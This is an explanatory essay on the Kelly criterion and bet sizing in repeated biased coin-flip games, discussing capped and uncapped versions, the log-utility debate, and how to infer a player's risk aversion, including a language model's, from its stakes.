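# How frontier language models size their bets in repeated coin-flip games

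## The repeated coin-flip game and its two objectives

Suppose a language model starts with $25 and can bet repeatedly, perhaps 300 times, on a coin that it knows lands heads 60% of the time. Bets pay even money, so a $5 bet on heads wins or loses $5. The problem is how much the model should bet on each flip.

The coin favours heads, so the player only has to decide how much to bet. Over 300 flips, one rule for sizing bets turns the $25 into about $10,000 in a typical game, while another almost always leaves the player with nothing.

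The $25 version of the game comes from *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Haghani and Dewey, 2016). Its 61 players were mostly students of economics and finance or young professionals at finance firms. They could stake any amount in their account, to the cent, on heads or tails, and had thirty minutes, enough for about 300 flips. Haghani and Dewey capped the winnings, but the basic game described here has no cap, and its player has no money outside the game.

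The bankroll is the money the player currently has available to bet. The stake fraction, f, is the share of the current bankroll that goes on one bet. The edge is the expected profit per unit staked. An even-money coin that wins with probability p has an edge of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so the 60% coin has an edge of 0.2, an average profit of twenty cents per dollar bet. Ruin means losing the whole bankroll, or so much of it that play cannot continue.

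### Staking for the most expected money

One natural aim is to have as much money as possible on average. The expected value of a bet is the average of the possible amounts of money, with each amount weighted by its probability. If the player stakes a fraction f, a win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so the expected multiplier is

p(1 + f) + (1 − p)(1 − f) = 1 + f(2p − 1).

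Betting a fraction f of the bankroll on the 60% coin multiplies expected wealth by 1 + 0.2f per flip. The flips are independent, so betting the same fraction each time gives an expected wealth after n flips of the starting bankroll times (1 + 0.2f)^n.

The expression is linear in f, so every dollar staked adds the same twenty cents of expected profit. Expected wealth is therefore largest at f = 1, where the player stakes the whole bankroll on every flip. Hsieh and Barmish (2017) point out in *On Kelly Betting* that a coin with even slightly more than a 50% chance of winning leads to the same all-in stake.

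Staking everything on each of ten flips of the 60% coin multiplies expected wealth by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, so a player who starts with $25 has an expected final wealth of about $155. But the player ends with money only by winning all ten flips, which has a probability of 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The $155 is an average of $25,600 in about six games out of a thousand and nothing in the rest. *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (Thorp, 2006) gives the general rule that an all-in player with probability p of winning each flip is ruined after n flips with probability 1 − pⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows.

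Staking everything is still correct for a risk-neutral player, who cares only about expected value and not about the spread of outcomes.

### Staking for the fastest growth

The best-known alternative comes from communication theory. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) describes a gambler whose private wire sends him the results of baseball games between equally matched teams while he can still bet at even money. If the wire is always right, he should bet everything and double his money each time. If it is sometimes wrong, each bet becomes a coin flip biased in his favour. Kelly observed that betting everything would still maximise the gambler's expected capital, but that the gambler "would be broke with probability one if he continued indefinitely".

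Kelly instead had the gambler bet the same fraction of his capital each time. After n flips with W wins and L losses, the bankroll is

starting bankroll × (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L.

Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. Divide the sum by n, and the average change in the logarithm of the bankroll per flip is (W/n) ln(1 + f) + (L/n) ln(1 − f). As the flips accumulate, the law of large numbers pushes the share of wins towards p and the share of losses towards 1 − p. What remains is the growth rate:

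g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

The long-run growth rate equals the expected change in log-wealth (the logarithm of the bankroll) on a single bet. So a player who maximises expected log-wealth one flip at a time also maximises the long-run growth rate, without needing to plan ahead.

To find the best fraction, differentiate:

g′(f) = p/(1 + f) − (1 − p)/(1 − f) = (2p − 1 − f) / ((1 + f)(1 − f)).

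The first term is what a slightly larger stake adds to log-wealth through wins, and it shrinks as f rises. The second is what the larger stake costs through losses, and it grows without limit as f approaches 1, because a player with almost nothing left is an enormous distance from recovery in logarithmic terms. The two balance when the numerator is zero:

f* = 2p − 1.

This is the Kelly fraction. For an even-money coin it equals the edge, so the player of the 60% coin stakes 20% of the bankroll. *Kelly Criterion* (Lototsky and Pollok, 2020) shows that the growth curve bends downward everywhere, so it has only one peak. In Haghani and Dewey's worked example of the $25 game, the first bet is $5. After a win, the bankroll is $30 and the next bet is $6; after a loss, they are $20 and $4. The stake rises after wins and falls after losses, the opposite of the gambler's habit of doubling up to recover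 a loss.

The same method covers bets that do not pay even money. Let r be the net payout per unit staked, so that a winning $1 bet returns the dollar and r dollars more. The growth rate becomes p ln(1 + rf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f), and setting its derivative to zero gives

f* = (rp − (1 − p))/r.

The numerator is again the edge, but it is now divided by the payout. A bet that pays two to one and wins 40% of the time has an edge of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, the same as the 60% coin, but its Kelly fraction is only 10%. The fraction is smaller because the profit comes from fewer, larger wins, and the bankroll has to last through the longer losing runs between them. When the edge is zero or negative, so is the formula's result, and a player who can only bet on that outcome should stake nothing.

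Kelly was interested in the wire. With logarithms to base two, the best attainable growth rate on even-money bets equals the noisy wire's information transmission rate, as Claude Shannon defined it. For a wire that is right 60% of the time, this is about 0.029 bits per bet, or 0.020 in natural logarithms, the figure that appears below.

### The growth curve of the 60% coin

At f = 0.2 the growth rate is 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 = 0.0201, or about 2.0% per flip, so the typical bankroll doubles in about 34 flips. Other stake fractions compare as follows for a player who starts with $25 and flips 100 times.

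| Stake fraction | Expected growth of money per flip | Growth rate per flip | Mean bankroll after 100 flips | Median bankroll after 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% | $181 | $113 |
| 20% (Kelly) | 4% | 2.0% | $1,263 | $187 |
| 30% | 6% | 1.5% | $8,483 | $109 |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% | $54,994 | $20 |
| 50% | 10% | −3.4% | $344,515 | $0.84 |
| 100% | 20% | minus infinity | $2.1 billion | $0 |

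In the table, the mean bankroll rises with the fraction staked, f, while the median rises up to the Kelly fraction and then falls. Staking more than the Kelly fraction for the true odds is overbetting. Between 20% and 39% here, overbetting makes the bankroll swing more and grow more slowly. The growth rate reaches zero near f = 0.39. Above that, the typical bankroll shrinks toward zero, even though its expected value rises faster than at smaller stakes.

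Breiman, in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, published five years after Kelly's paper, credits the discovery of this critical fraction to Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage. With probability one, the player's fortune grows without bound if the fraction bet is below the critical value and tends to zero if it is above. A player who always keeps something back can never reach zero if money is infinitely divisible, so Thorp extends "ruin" to cover a bankroll that eventually drops below any given positive amount. With a minimum bet of one cent, the distinction hardly matters, because a player with only a few cents can no longer bet a fixed fraction.

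For a small edge, the growth rate is approximately (2p − 1)f − f²/2, which explains the shape of the curve. The first term is a gain proportional to the stake, and the second is a penalty proportional to the stake's square. The expression peaks when the stake equals the edge and returns to zero at twice the edge. Thorp's worked example is a coin that wins 53% of the time. Its Kelly fraction is 6%, its critical fraction is just under 12%, and at the Kelly stake the bankroll takes about 385 bets to double. A casino player with the same edge who keeps staking 13% of the bankroll is headed for ruin, even though the stake may seem cautious.

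The approximation also shows that a modest error in bet size reduces growth only a little. Staking half the Kelly fraction keeps about three-quarters of the growth, as the 10% row shows. Gamblers call deliberately staking a fixed part of the Kelly fraction "fractional Kelly". Staking 1.5 times the Kelly fraction, 30% instead of 20%, loses about as much growth as staking half, but makes the player's bankroll swing much more widely.

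### Why the mean and the median part company

A player who bets a flat $1 on each of ten flips ends with $27 both on average and in the median game, which has six wins and four losses. The two figures match because wins and losses add up.

If the player stakes 20% of the bankroll each time, the mean and median results differ. Ten flips multiply the expected bankroll by 1.04¹⁰, or 1.48, which brings it to $37. The median result, six wins and four losses, multiplies the starting bankroll by 1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴, or 1.22, which brings it to a little under $31. The gap comes from compounding. A 20% win and a 20% loss, in either order, leave 96% of the original money, so the player has to win more often than lose to stay level. Consecutive wins build on each other, so the tenth win in a row earns far more than the first. These long runs are rare, but they raise the mean without changing the median.

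Haghani and Dewey calculate that over 300 flips, a Kelly bettor who starts with $25 has an expected final bankroll of $3,220,637 and a median of $10,504. Only about 4% of such bettors finish above the mean. Roughly half of the expected value comes from games with 208 heads or more, compared with a typical 180. Fewer than one game in a thousand has that many heads. At a 40% stake, the gap between mean and median is even wider, with a mean of about $266 billion and a median of $12.

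The same effect occurs with a fair coin. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) uses one that raises the player's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. Expected wealth grows by 5% per toss. But one head and one tail together leave 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the starting wealth, so the typical player loses about 5% per toss. This is equivalent to staking 40% of the bankroll on a fair coin that pays 1.25 to one. That stake is four times the Kelly fraction of 10%, at which the typical bankroll would grow.

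### The case for log-wealth, and its limits

A player can try to maximize the typical outcome or the average one. Kelly argued for long-run growth, which favors the typical outcome, by comparing two gamblers who play forever. With probability one, a gambler who bets the Kelly fraction eventually gets ahead of a gambler who bets any other fixed fraction, and stays ahead. Breiman extended the result to rivals who vary their stakes, and also showed that the Kelly bettor's expected time to reach a distant target is, in the limit, the shortest.

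That argument holds only in the long run. After one flip of the 60% coin, an all-in player is ahead of a Kelly bettor 60% of the time. After two flips the figure is 36%, and after ten it is 0.6%. Kelly conceded that in a game with a fixed end, the choice depends on how the gambler values being broke against having a fortune. He also noted that his rule fails if the gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. Nothing compounds in that case, so he should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected value.

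Peters and Gell-Mann argue that because real decisions unfold over time, a theory of rational choice should start from growth over time rather than expected wealth. Their argument is persuasive for a game of 300 compounding flips but much less so for a single flip, and they accept that their methods offer little insight into a true one-off bet. Ziemba (2016) recounts that the economist Paul Samuelson was a prominent critic of treating log-wealth as the right goal. Ziemba lists maximising median wealth among the log-wealth rule's good properties and the very large bets it can call for among the bad ones.

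Those large bets make the player's bankroll swing widely. A player who stakes the full Kelly fraction on the 60% coin is behind after ten flips in 37% of games. Hsieh and Barmish give a more extreme case, a coin that wins 99% of the time. Its Kelly fraction is 98%, so a single loss takes 98% of the bankroll, and the chance of at least one loss in 252 bets is 92%. A player can accept all of Kelly's mathematics and still reasonably prefer to stake less, while a risk-neutral player can accept it and stake more.

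The question matters for language models because people now use them as agents that carry out long series of actions on a user's behalf, and some of those actions allocate money or other resources. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tests such agents on a season of football betting and notes that even a forecaster more accurate than the betting public can go broke if it misjudges its edge on some of its bets.

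## The best stake under the game's actual rules

A 20% stake is best when the player wants to maximize expected log-wealth, has no money outside the game and can win without limit. Real experiments rarely meet all three conditions. An experimenter may announce the number of flips, cap the winnings, recruit people who have savings, or play for points, and these choices can move the best stake far from 20%.

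### A known last flip

Suppose the player has $25 and one flip left, with a 60% chance of winning. Staking everything leaves $50 or nothing, an average of $30. Staking 20% leaves $30 or $20, an average of $26. A player who wants the most money on average should therefore stake everything. The usual reason to avoid going broke is that it prevents later bets, and there are none after the last flip.

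A known end does not make every player stake more. With no cap and no outside money, the risk-neutral player stakes everything on every flip, and the log-wealth player always stakes 20%. The number of flips left affects these players' stakes only when another rule, such as a cap, makes a dollar worth more at one bankroll than at another.

Sometimes the player does not know which flip will be the last. Haghani and Dewey ended their game after a set time, so faster players got more flips. The writer Gwern, who solves several versions of their game in *The Kelly Coin-Flipping Game*, suggests giving each flip a small chance of ending play, such as 1%. Each stake then has to suit both a player who continues and one who must stop with the money in the account.

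### A cap on winnings

Haghani and Dewey capped the payout at $250, ten times the starting bankroll. A risk-neutral player who knows about the cap has to stop staking everything at some point, because money won above $250 is worth nothing.

Backward induction finds the best stakes by starting at the end of the game and working towards the beginning. Let V(w, b) be the expected final bankroll of a player who has w dollars and b flips left and who plays as well as possible from there. With no flips left, V(w, 0) = w. With flips left, a stake of x changes the bankroll to H after heads and to T after tails. T is w − x, and H is w + x or $250, whichever is smaller. V(w, b) is then the largest value that any allowed stake can give to

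0.6 × V(H, b − 1) + 0.4 × V(T, b − 1).

With one flip left, a player who has $100 should stake all of it, since a win brings the bankroll to $200, which is still below the cap. A player who has $200 should stake $50. A win then reaches the cap exactly, a loss leaves $150, and the average is $210. Staking the whole $200 would average $150, less than the player would keep by not betting. Once the player knows what every bankroll is worth with one flip left, the formula gives the best stakes with two flips left, then three, back to the first flip.

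With $25 and four flips, one optimal plan is to stake everything on each of the first three flips and, if all three bets win, stake $50 of the resulting $200 on the fourth. This plan yields $45.36 on average. Staking everything on all four flips yields an average of $32.40, and extra flips don't raise that average, because a player who always stakes everything still has to win four times in a row.

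The table compares the best possible average with the averages from two simple betting rules. Gwern estimated the 20% column from 5,000 simulated games for each number of flips.

| Flips allowed | Best possible average | Staking 20% each time | Staking everything until the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30.00 | $26.00 | $30.00 |
| 4 | $45.36 | $29.30 | $32.40 |
| 23 | $93.85 | $58.70 | $32.40 |
| 100 | $192.10 | $168.40 | $32.40 |
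| 300 | $246.61 | $236.20 | $32.40 |

The Kelly stake does worst relative to the optimum in games of about two dozen flips. With 300 flips, almost any sensible rule reaches the cap, so the differences are small. Gwern found that 12% is the best constant fraction to stake over 300 flips.

A property of even-money bets, on which Viswanathan (2016) builds the solutions in *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy*, explains the $246.61 more neatly. A stake raises the bankroll after heads by as much as it lowers it after tails, so the current bankroll is always the unweighted average of the two that can follow it. The final bankrolls, averaged with equal weight over all 2³⁰⁰ sequences of heads and tails, must therefore come to $25. The player can choose how to spread the money over the sequences but can't change that average.

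A player who values every dollar up to $250 equally should aim to finish with $250 on the likeliest sequences of flips, which are those with the most heads. Starting with $25, the player can cover a tenth of all possible sequences. The best strategy therefore finishes with $250 if roughly 161 or more of the 300 flips land heads, and with nothing otherwise. The 60% coin produces that many heads about 98.6% of the time, so the expected payoff is the $246.61 in the table.

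The Kelly fraction depends only on the coin's bias, but this plan would be the same for a 55% coin or a 70% coin, because sequences with more heads would still be more likely. In *Investing Lessons from Gambling on Coin Flips*, Michael James (2016) noticed the odd result that the best strategy does not depend on the bias when the cap and the number of flips are known and the player values each dollar equally.

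The best stake is often not unique. Sequences with the same number of heads are equally likely, so the player has some choice over which borderline sequences to cover. With $25 and 300 flips, any first stake from about 50 cents to a little over $4 (2% to about 17% of the bankroll) has the same expected value, while the $5 Kelly stake is slightly too large. It would therefore be a mistake to mark a 3% stake as timid, since it is as good as a 16% stake.

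A floor on the bankroll also changes the best stake. *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studies a player who maximises expected log-wealth on an even-money coin that wins 55% of the time, so the Kelly fraction is 10%. Play ends if the bankroll falls to $100, and the player then keeps only $10. The best fixed stake is far below 10% for players who start close to the floor and rises towards 10% for those who start further away. If the player instead keeps $90 after hitting the floor, the best stake can rise above the Kelly fraction, because the payout covers part of the loss. For example, someone with $105 who stakes 22% and loses would have about $82 left but receives $90.

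### Money outside the game

The Kelly calculation treats the bankroll as everything the player owns. Few people who sit down to a $25 game are in that position.

Viswanathan gives the player extra wealth that the bets never touch and assumes that the player maximises the expected logarithm of the total. With game money g and outside money w, the best stake on a single flip is a fraction

(2p − 1)(1 + w/g)

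of the game money. This is the ordinary Kelly stake applied to total wealth. A player with $1 in the game and $1,000 outside would like to stake 20% of $1,001, about $200, on the 60% coin. The rules allow only $1, so the player stakes all of it.

In a longer game, the best first stake is below 100%. For the same player with 25 flips ahead, Viswanathan calculates a first stake of about 66% of the game money. This is well above 20% because the dollar is only a thousandth of the player's total wealth. The logarithm is almost a straight line over so small a range, which makes the player nearly risk-neutral about losing the dollar. But the player needs game money to make the next 24 favourable bets, and a long winning run could turn the dollar into thousands or millions. The curve of the logarithm does matter at those amounts, so it is worth holding some of the dollar back. If the game money becomes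 much larger than the outside money, the best stake falls towards 20%.

Viswanathan concludes that many of Haghani and Dewey's players could have been rational to stake more than the Kelly fraction. That is fair for large stakes in general, but the player he models faces no cap on winnings, while Haghani and Dewey told their players that there was one, without saying what it was. Someone with savings who values each dollar equally up to a modest cap has no reason to stake everything with hundreds of flips left.

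### Whether the winnings are paid

Haghani and Dewey paid their players by cheque, so the players could compare a possible $250 with the rest of their money. If an experimenter pays nothing, the bankroll is only a score, and the player's goal depends on the instructions. A player told to finish with the highest average bankroll should stake everything when there is no cap. Finishing with more than the other player is a different goal. *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization* (2023) describes two friends who compare their winnings at a casino. In the comments, its author accepts that a friend who cares only about coming out ahead should go all in, because losing by a dollar is then as bad as losing everything.

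The best stake also depends on when players are paid. If the experimenter pays out after every flip and doesn't let players restake their winnings, the winnings can't compound. Kelly's example is a gambler who can bet one dollar a week but can't reinvest what he wins.

A language model has to get most of this information from the prompt. A prompt that mentions only $25 and a 60% coin leaves out whether the $25 is all the money that matters, whether anyone will collect the winnings, and when play will stop. A large stake may then reflect an assumption about the missing rules as much as an attitude to risk.

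### Haghani and Dewey's 61 players

Haghani and Dewey ran their experiment in offices and classrooms with 49 men and 12 women, in groups of two to fifteen. Fourteen of the players were junior employees of two asset-management firms. The instructions stated the 60% chance of heads in bold type. Each player started with $25, had thirty minutes, and learned about the $250 cap only when they placed a bet that could reach it.

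In the experimenters' simulations, a player who staked any constant fraction between 10% and 20% for 300 flips reached the cap about 95% of the time. At a constant 5% or 40%, the player reached it about 70% of the time.

The players did much worse than that. Only 21% reached the cap, even though Haghani and Dewey counted anyone who finished with $200 or more as having reached it. Another 28% went bust, which meant finishing with less than $2. The remaining 51% ended with $75 on average, and the average payout across all 61 players was $91.

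The comparison with 95% is somewhat harsh, because the players made only 7,253 flips in total, about 119 each. Some stopped early after going bust or reaching the cap, and others may have been slow. But even a player who bets 20% of the bankroll each time and is limited to 119 flips averages $185 in Gwern's simulations, about twice what the players earned.

Eighteen players staked their whole bankroll on a single flip, some of them on tails. Forty-one bet on tails at least once, and 29 did so more than five times. Some rules may justify a large stake, but none justify betting on tails if the player believes the stated odds, because the same money on heads wins more often and pays the same. Doubt about the odds explains little of the betting on tails, since three-quarters of those who answered a question about the coin afterwards said they believed in the 60% bias. The players who bet on tails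 most often tended to do so right after a run of heads.

The average stake was 15% of the bankroll, close to the best constant fraction for the capped game, but players hurt their results by betting too little and then too much. Many told the experimenters that they thought it best to double up after losses. Others made small, constant bets to avoid going broke. Only five had heard of the Kelly criterion. One of them barely doubled the starting $25, and another had only broken even after about 100 flips.

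### Does Kelly need logarithmic utility?

Even if an experimenter removes the cap and tells the player that the $25 is all the money they have, the best stake still depends on what the player wants. Writers on the Kelly criterion disagree about whether anything in the game itself can determine what the player should want.

A utility function assigns each amount of money a number for how much a player values it. It is linear for a risk-neutral player and logarithmic for a log-wealth player. According to *A resource theory of gambling* (2025), Samuelson objected that no single strategy can maximise every utility function, so Kelly can't be right for everyone. *Betting Around the Clock* (2026) contrasts him with the economist Harry Markowitz, who accepted in 1976 that no strategy beats Kelly in the long run. The two positions are compatible, because a strategy can do best in the long run without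 maximising a particular player's utility over 300 flips.

Two online essays from 2021 debate this question. In *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility*, SimonM argues that Kelly is about repeated bets. Equal percentage gains and losses shrink a bankroll that compounds, and larger swings shrink it more. SimonM's example is Peters and Gell-Mann's coin, which adds 50% to the stake on heads and removes 40% on tails. The typical player who stakes everything on each flip loses money over time, but someone who stakes a tenth of their money each time gains 0.8% over one head and one tail, since 1.05 × 0.96 = 1.008. On this view, anyone who faces such bets repeatedly has to keep some of their money out of each one.

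Abram Demski replied in *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*. Let S₁ and S₂ be the amounts by which two independent bets multiply the bankroll. The expected result of making both is

E[S₁ × S₂ × bankroll] = E[S₁] × E[S₂] × bankroll.

A risk-neutral player maximizes expected wealth after two bets by maximizing the expected growth from each one, which on the 60% coin means staking everything both times. The same holds for 300 bets, so repetition gives this player no reason to stake less. Demski concludes that people who find this behaviour crazy, as most do, have learned that their utility isn't linear in money.

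The algebra is correct, and it refutes the simple version of SimonM's argument. Repetition can still matter, however. Viswanathan's player with $1,000 at home should stake all of a $1 bankroll on a single flip but only 66% of it on the first of 25. The stake depends on the number of flips here only because the player's utility is curved.

Another defence of Kelly is that the share of wins in a long game will be close to 60%, and the Kelly stake does best when it is. Demski answers with a different gamble, a fair coin that returns three times the stake on heads. A player who stakes half the bankroll each time doubles it on heads and halves it on tails, so $100 is still $100 after 50 heads and 50 tails. But 51 heads in 100 flips leave $400 and 49 leave $25, which average $212.50. As the game goes on, the share of heads settles near half, but the number of heads above or below half doesn't settle.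 Each head that replaces a tail quadruples the final sum, so a player who cares about the mean can't ignore these deviations.

Someone could defend Kelly betting by saying they want the highest median outcome. Demski thinks maximizing the median is a poor principle in general, because it ignores how bad the worst 49% of outcomes are. He is right, but the objection is weaker against Kelly betting, because the stake that gives the best median also keeps the player from losing everything.

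The most ambitious defence is ergodicity economics, the programme that the physicist Ole Peters leads. It starts from the idea that a quantity is ergodic if its average over many copies of a gamble at the same moment equals its average over a single player's history. The growth rate of a compounding bankroll is ergodic, but the bankroll itself is not, which is why the mean and the median differed so much in the uncapped game.

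In *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria*, Abramowitz (2025) assumes that players want the highest growth rate over time and looks for a function of money that changes by a similar amount each round. If wins and losses add up, as with flat $1 bets, that function is money itself, and the player should maximise expected money. If they multiply the player's money, the function is the logarithm, and the player should bet the Kelly fraction. Log utility then comes from how the money grows, not from personal taste. Abramowitz holds that there is no determinate answer for a single flip when nothing is specified about what follows.

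*Kelly betting vs expectation maximization* illustrates the idea with two friends at a casino. Each has $100 and can play a double-or-nothing game with a 60% chance of winning. Alice can buy 100 separate $1 tickets, which win or lose independently. Bob can buy only one ticket, at any price. If Alice spends everything, she will have close to $120, and she can keep growing her money by about 20% a round. If Bob spends everything, he has a 40% chance of losing it all. His money grows fastest in the long run if he stakes 20% of it each round, which gives growth of about 2% a round.

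A player with ordinary logarithmic utility would stake nearly everything in Alice's game, where the chance of losing all 100 tickets at once is negligible, and 20% in Bob's. So the contrast between the two games, though real, doesn't show that Bob needs a new theory of choice. A risk-neutral player would stake everything in both games and would not regret it.

In the comments under SimonM's essay, Demski mainly objects that Peters assumes the logarithm from the start. Growth could equally be measured as a difference, and choosing to measure it as a ratio already amounts to taking logs. He adds that a real player never faces an endless sequence of identical bets, so someone has to invent the sequence before averaging over it. The first objection seems decisive against the claim that the mathematics alone makes Kelly correct. Abramowitz openly calls the pursuit of time-average growth a "decision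 axiom". A player can reject that axiom without making an error in arithmetic. Peters's approach does explain well why the same person might sensibly treat money as linear in one game and logarithmic in another.

John Wentworth, another commenter, tried to derive logarithmic utility from symmetry. If a player doesn't care about the order of the bets, their preferences should depend on a sum of contributions, one from each bet, and logarithms turn a product of returns into such a sum. He said he did not yet have the full argument. The gap is large, because linear utility passes the same test. The final bankroll is the exponential of the summed logarithms, so it too depends on such a sum and not on the order of the bets.

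The economist Jan Mossin showed that for a family of utility functions, which includes the logarithm and various powers of wealth, future bets leave the current stake unchanged. A player whose utility is −1/wealth, for example, stakes about 10% on the 60% coin whether one flip remains or a thousand, and never moves towards the Kelly stake of 20%. Demski had believed that players with all sorts of utility functions would end up betting Kelly if they had enough bets ahead of them. This has some intuitive appeal, because future opportunities do change what money is worth now. In his example, someone has $2.50 and needs $5 for the bus. If a stranger offers a double-or-nothing bet, the $2.50 becomes worth half a bus ride.

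Demski concedes one argument for Kelly betting that does not depend on log utility. SimonM had claimed that any other strategy beats Kelly at most half the time, which would matter to someone who wants to be richer than their neighbours. But this becomes reliable only as the game gets longer. After a single flip, an all-in player is more likely than not to be ahead of a Kelly bettor.

A game with no last flip is the hardest case for the risk-neutral player. Someone who stakes everything on every flip is certain to lose it all eventually, and one commenter under *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization* took this as proof that the policy is self-defeating. Another replied that a Kelly bettor who never leaves the casino never spends any winnings either, so the problem comes from the endless game. With a limit of 100 flips, the all-in player will almost certainly go broke, knows this, and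 would still choose the same stakes again for the tiny chance of an enormous sum. The first commenter was largely persuaded.

Demski has the stronger argument on the central question: in an uncapped game, a preference for staking 20% of the bankroll rather than all of it has to come from what the player values. He still calls Kelly a decent rule of thumb, because most people seem to value money roughly logarithmically. Haghani and Dewey suspect that most people are more cautious than logarithmic utility implies.

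## Reading an objective from a record of stakes

In an uncapped game with no outside money, two players who agree about the coin and make no mistakes will stake different amounts only if they value money differently. An observer can therefore infer how a player values money by finding the utility function that would make the player's stakes optimal. This requires a family of utility functions with one adjustable number, so that each stake corresponds to one member of the family.

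### From a stake to a number

The usual family is utility with constant relative risk aversion:

U(w) = w^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), or ln w when γ = 1.

Here w is the bankroll and γ (gamma) is the player's relative risk aversion, which measures how strongly the player avoids proportional losses. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) uses this family to measure risk attitudes in a study of language models.

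The value of one more dollar is proportional to w^(−γ), where w is the bankroll, so doubling the bankroll divides that value by 2^γ. If γ is 0, an extra dollar is always worth the same and the player is risk-neutral. If γ is 1, the player has log-wealth utility, and an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the money. If γ is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. A player with a negative γ values each dollar more than the last and seeks risk.

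A player in this family stakes the same fraction of a $25 bankroll as of a $25,000 one. Mossin showed that later flips don't change the current stake either, so an observer can treat each flip as if it were the only one.

On an even-money coin that wins with probability p, the expected utility of staking a fraction f is

p U(w(1 + f)) + (1 − p) U(w(1 − f)).

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero and cancelling the factors of w gives

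p(1 + f)^(−γ) = (1 − p)(1 − f)^(−γ).

Moving the terms in f to one side turns this into ((1 + f)/(1 − f))^γ = p/(1 − p), and taking logarithms gives

γ = ln(p/(1 − p)) / ln((1 + f)/(1 − f)).

*Fortune's Formula or the Road to Ruin?* (Whelan, 2023) solves the problem for a bet at any odds, and its solution reduces to this one at even money.

For the 60% coin, the numerator is ln 1.5, or 0.405. A 10% stake makes the denominator 0.201, so γ is about 2. A 20% stake gives a γ of exactly 1, which corresponds to maximizing expected log wealth. γ is about 0.48 for a 40% stake, 0.14 for a 90% stake and 0.08 for a 99% stake.

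The formula gives γ = 0 for a player who stakes everything, but a risk-seeking player would do the same, because the rules don't allow a larger bet. An all-in stake therefore shows only that γ is zero or less. No finite γ leads to a stake of zero on a coin that the player thinks is favourable, so extreme caution within this family can't explain a model's refusal to bet. The model may instead doubt the odds or object to gambling.

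Gamblers often use the shortcut of dividing the Kelly fraction by γ. Elm Wealth (2021), for example, describes an investor with twice a Kelly bettor's risk aversion as a "half-Kelly bettor". The shortcut works well for the 60% coin, where it gives 10% and a player with γ = 2 stakes 10.1%. Whelan warns that it is a poor guide in general. For a coin that wins 90% of the time, half the Kelly fraction is 40%, but a player with γ = 2 stakes 50%.

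### Patterns across several flips

A first stake of $5 from a $25 bankroll could come from a player who always stakes 20%, one who always bets $5, or one who plans to double the bet after every loss. The stake on the second flip starts to distinguish them. In the table, the first three players open with $5 and the last opens with the whole $25.

| Pattern | Next stake after a win | Next stake after a loss | γ implied by the next stake |
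|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 20% | $6 of $30 | $4 of $20 | 1 in both cases |
| Fixed $5 | $5 of $30 | $5 of $20 | 1.2 after a win, 0.8 after a loss |
| Doubling after losses | $5 of $30 | $10 of $20 | 1.2 after a win, 0.4 after a loss |
| Everything each time | $50 of $50 | Nothing left to stake | 0 or less |

Short of all-in play, only betting a constant fraction of the bankroll gives the same γ at every bankroll size. Betting a fixed dollar amount implies that γ rises as the player gets richer. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a fixed amount is optimal under some utility functions outside this family. Atanasov, Dana and colleagues (2019), in *Edge & Endowment Insensitivity in Bet Sizing*, found that people playing for small sums on a favourable coin staked a smaller share of the bankroll as it grew.

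Doubling after losses is harder to justify. Haghani and Dewey point out that the stake should depend on the account balance and not on earlier results, because the flips are independent. A player who needs to reach a target may also stake more when behind, but does so in response to the balance. An experimenter can tell the two behaviors apart by comparing stakes at the same balance after a win and after a loss.

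If the stakes jump towards 100% on the last flip, the player may have money outside the game, or may think that going broke matters only while flips remain. If the stakes shrink as the bankroll approaches some figure, the player may expect a cap there.

Here is an invented record from the 60% coin. The player knows that the sixth flip is the last, that there is no cap, and that stakes must be whole dollars.

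| Flip | Bankroll | Stake | Share of bankroll | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25 | $10 | 40% | Win |
| 2 | $35 | $14 | 40% | Loss |
| 3 | $21 | $8 | 38% | Loss |
| 4 | $13 | $5 | 38% | Win |
| 5 | $18 | $7 | 39% | Win |
| 6 | $25 | $10 | 40% | Win |

Every stake is 40% of the bankroll, rounded to the nearest dollar. The stakes range from $5 to $14, so the player isn't betting a fixed amount, and they fall after both losses, which rules out doubling after a loss. The player stakes $10 on both the first and last flips, when the bankroll is $25, so neither the recent wins nor the approaching end affected the stake. The implied γ stays between 0.48 and 0.51, about halfway between a risk-neutral player and a log-wealth player. On this reading, the player is overbetting by staking twice the Kelly fraction.

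### Belief or taste?

That reading assumes the player believes the stated 60%. A player who maximises expected log-wealth but believes the coin wins 70% of the time would have made every bet in the record, because the Kelly fraction for a 70% coin is 40%. So would a more cautious player, with γ = 2, who believes the coin wins about 84% of the time.

More flips of the same kind don't help. The formula for γ can be rearranged as

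γ × ln((1 + f)/(1 − f)) = ln(p/(1 − p)),

where p is now the probability that the player believes. This is one equation with two unknowns, γ and p, and another hundred bets at 40% only repeat it. Without some check on beliefs, even an erratic record proves little. A risk-neutral player who thinks the coin is fair expects to break even on an even-money bet of any size, on heads or tails, so any sequence of stakes is consistent with that player.

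One solution is to change the payout while keeping the same coin. If a winning $1 bet earns r dollars, the equation becomes

γ × ln((1 + rf)/(1 − f)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) + ln r.

Stakes at two different payouts give two equations, enough to find both the player's belief and γ if neither changes. At a payout of two to one, the player with γ = 0.48 who believes the chance of winning is 60% stakes about 75% of the bankroll, while the log-wealth player who believes it is 70% stakes 55%.

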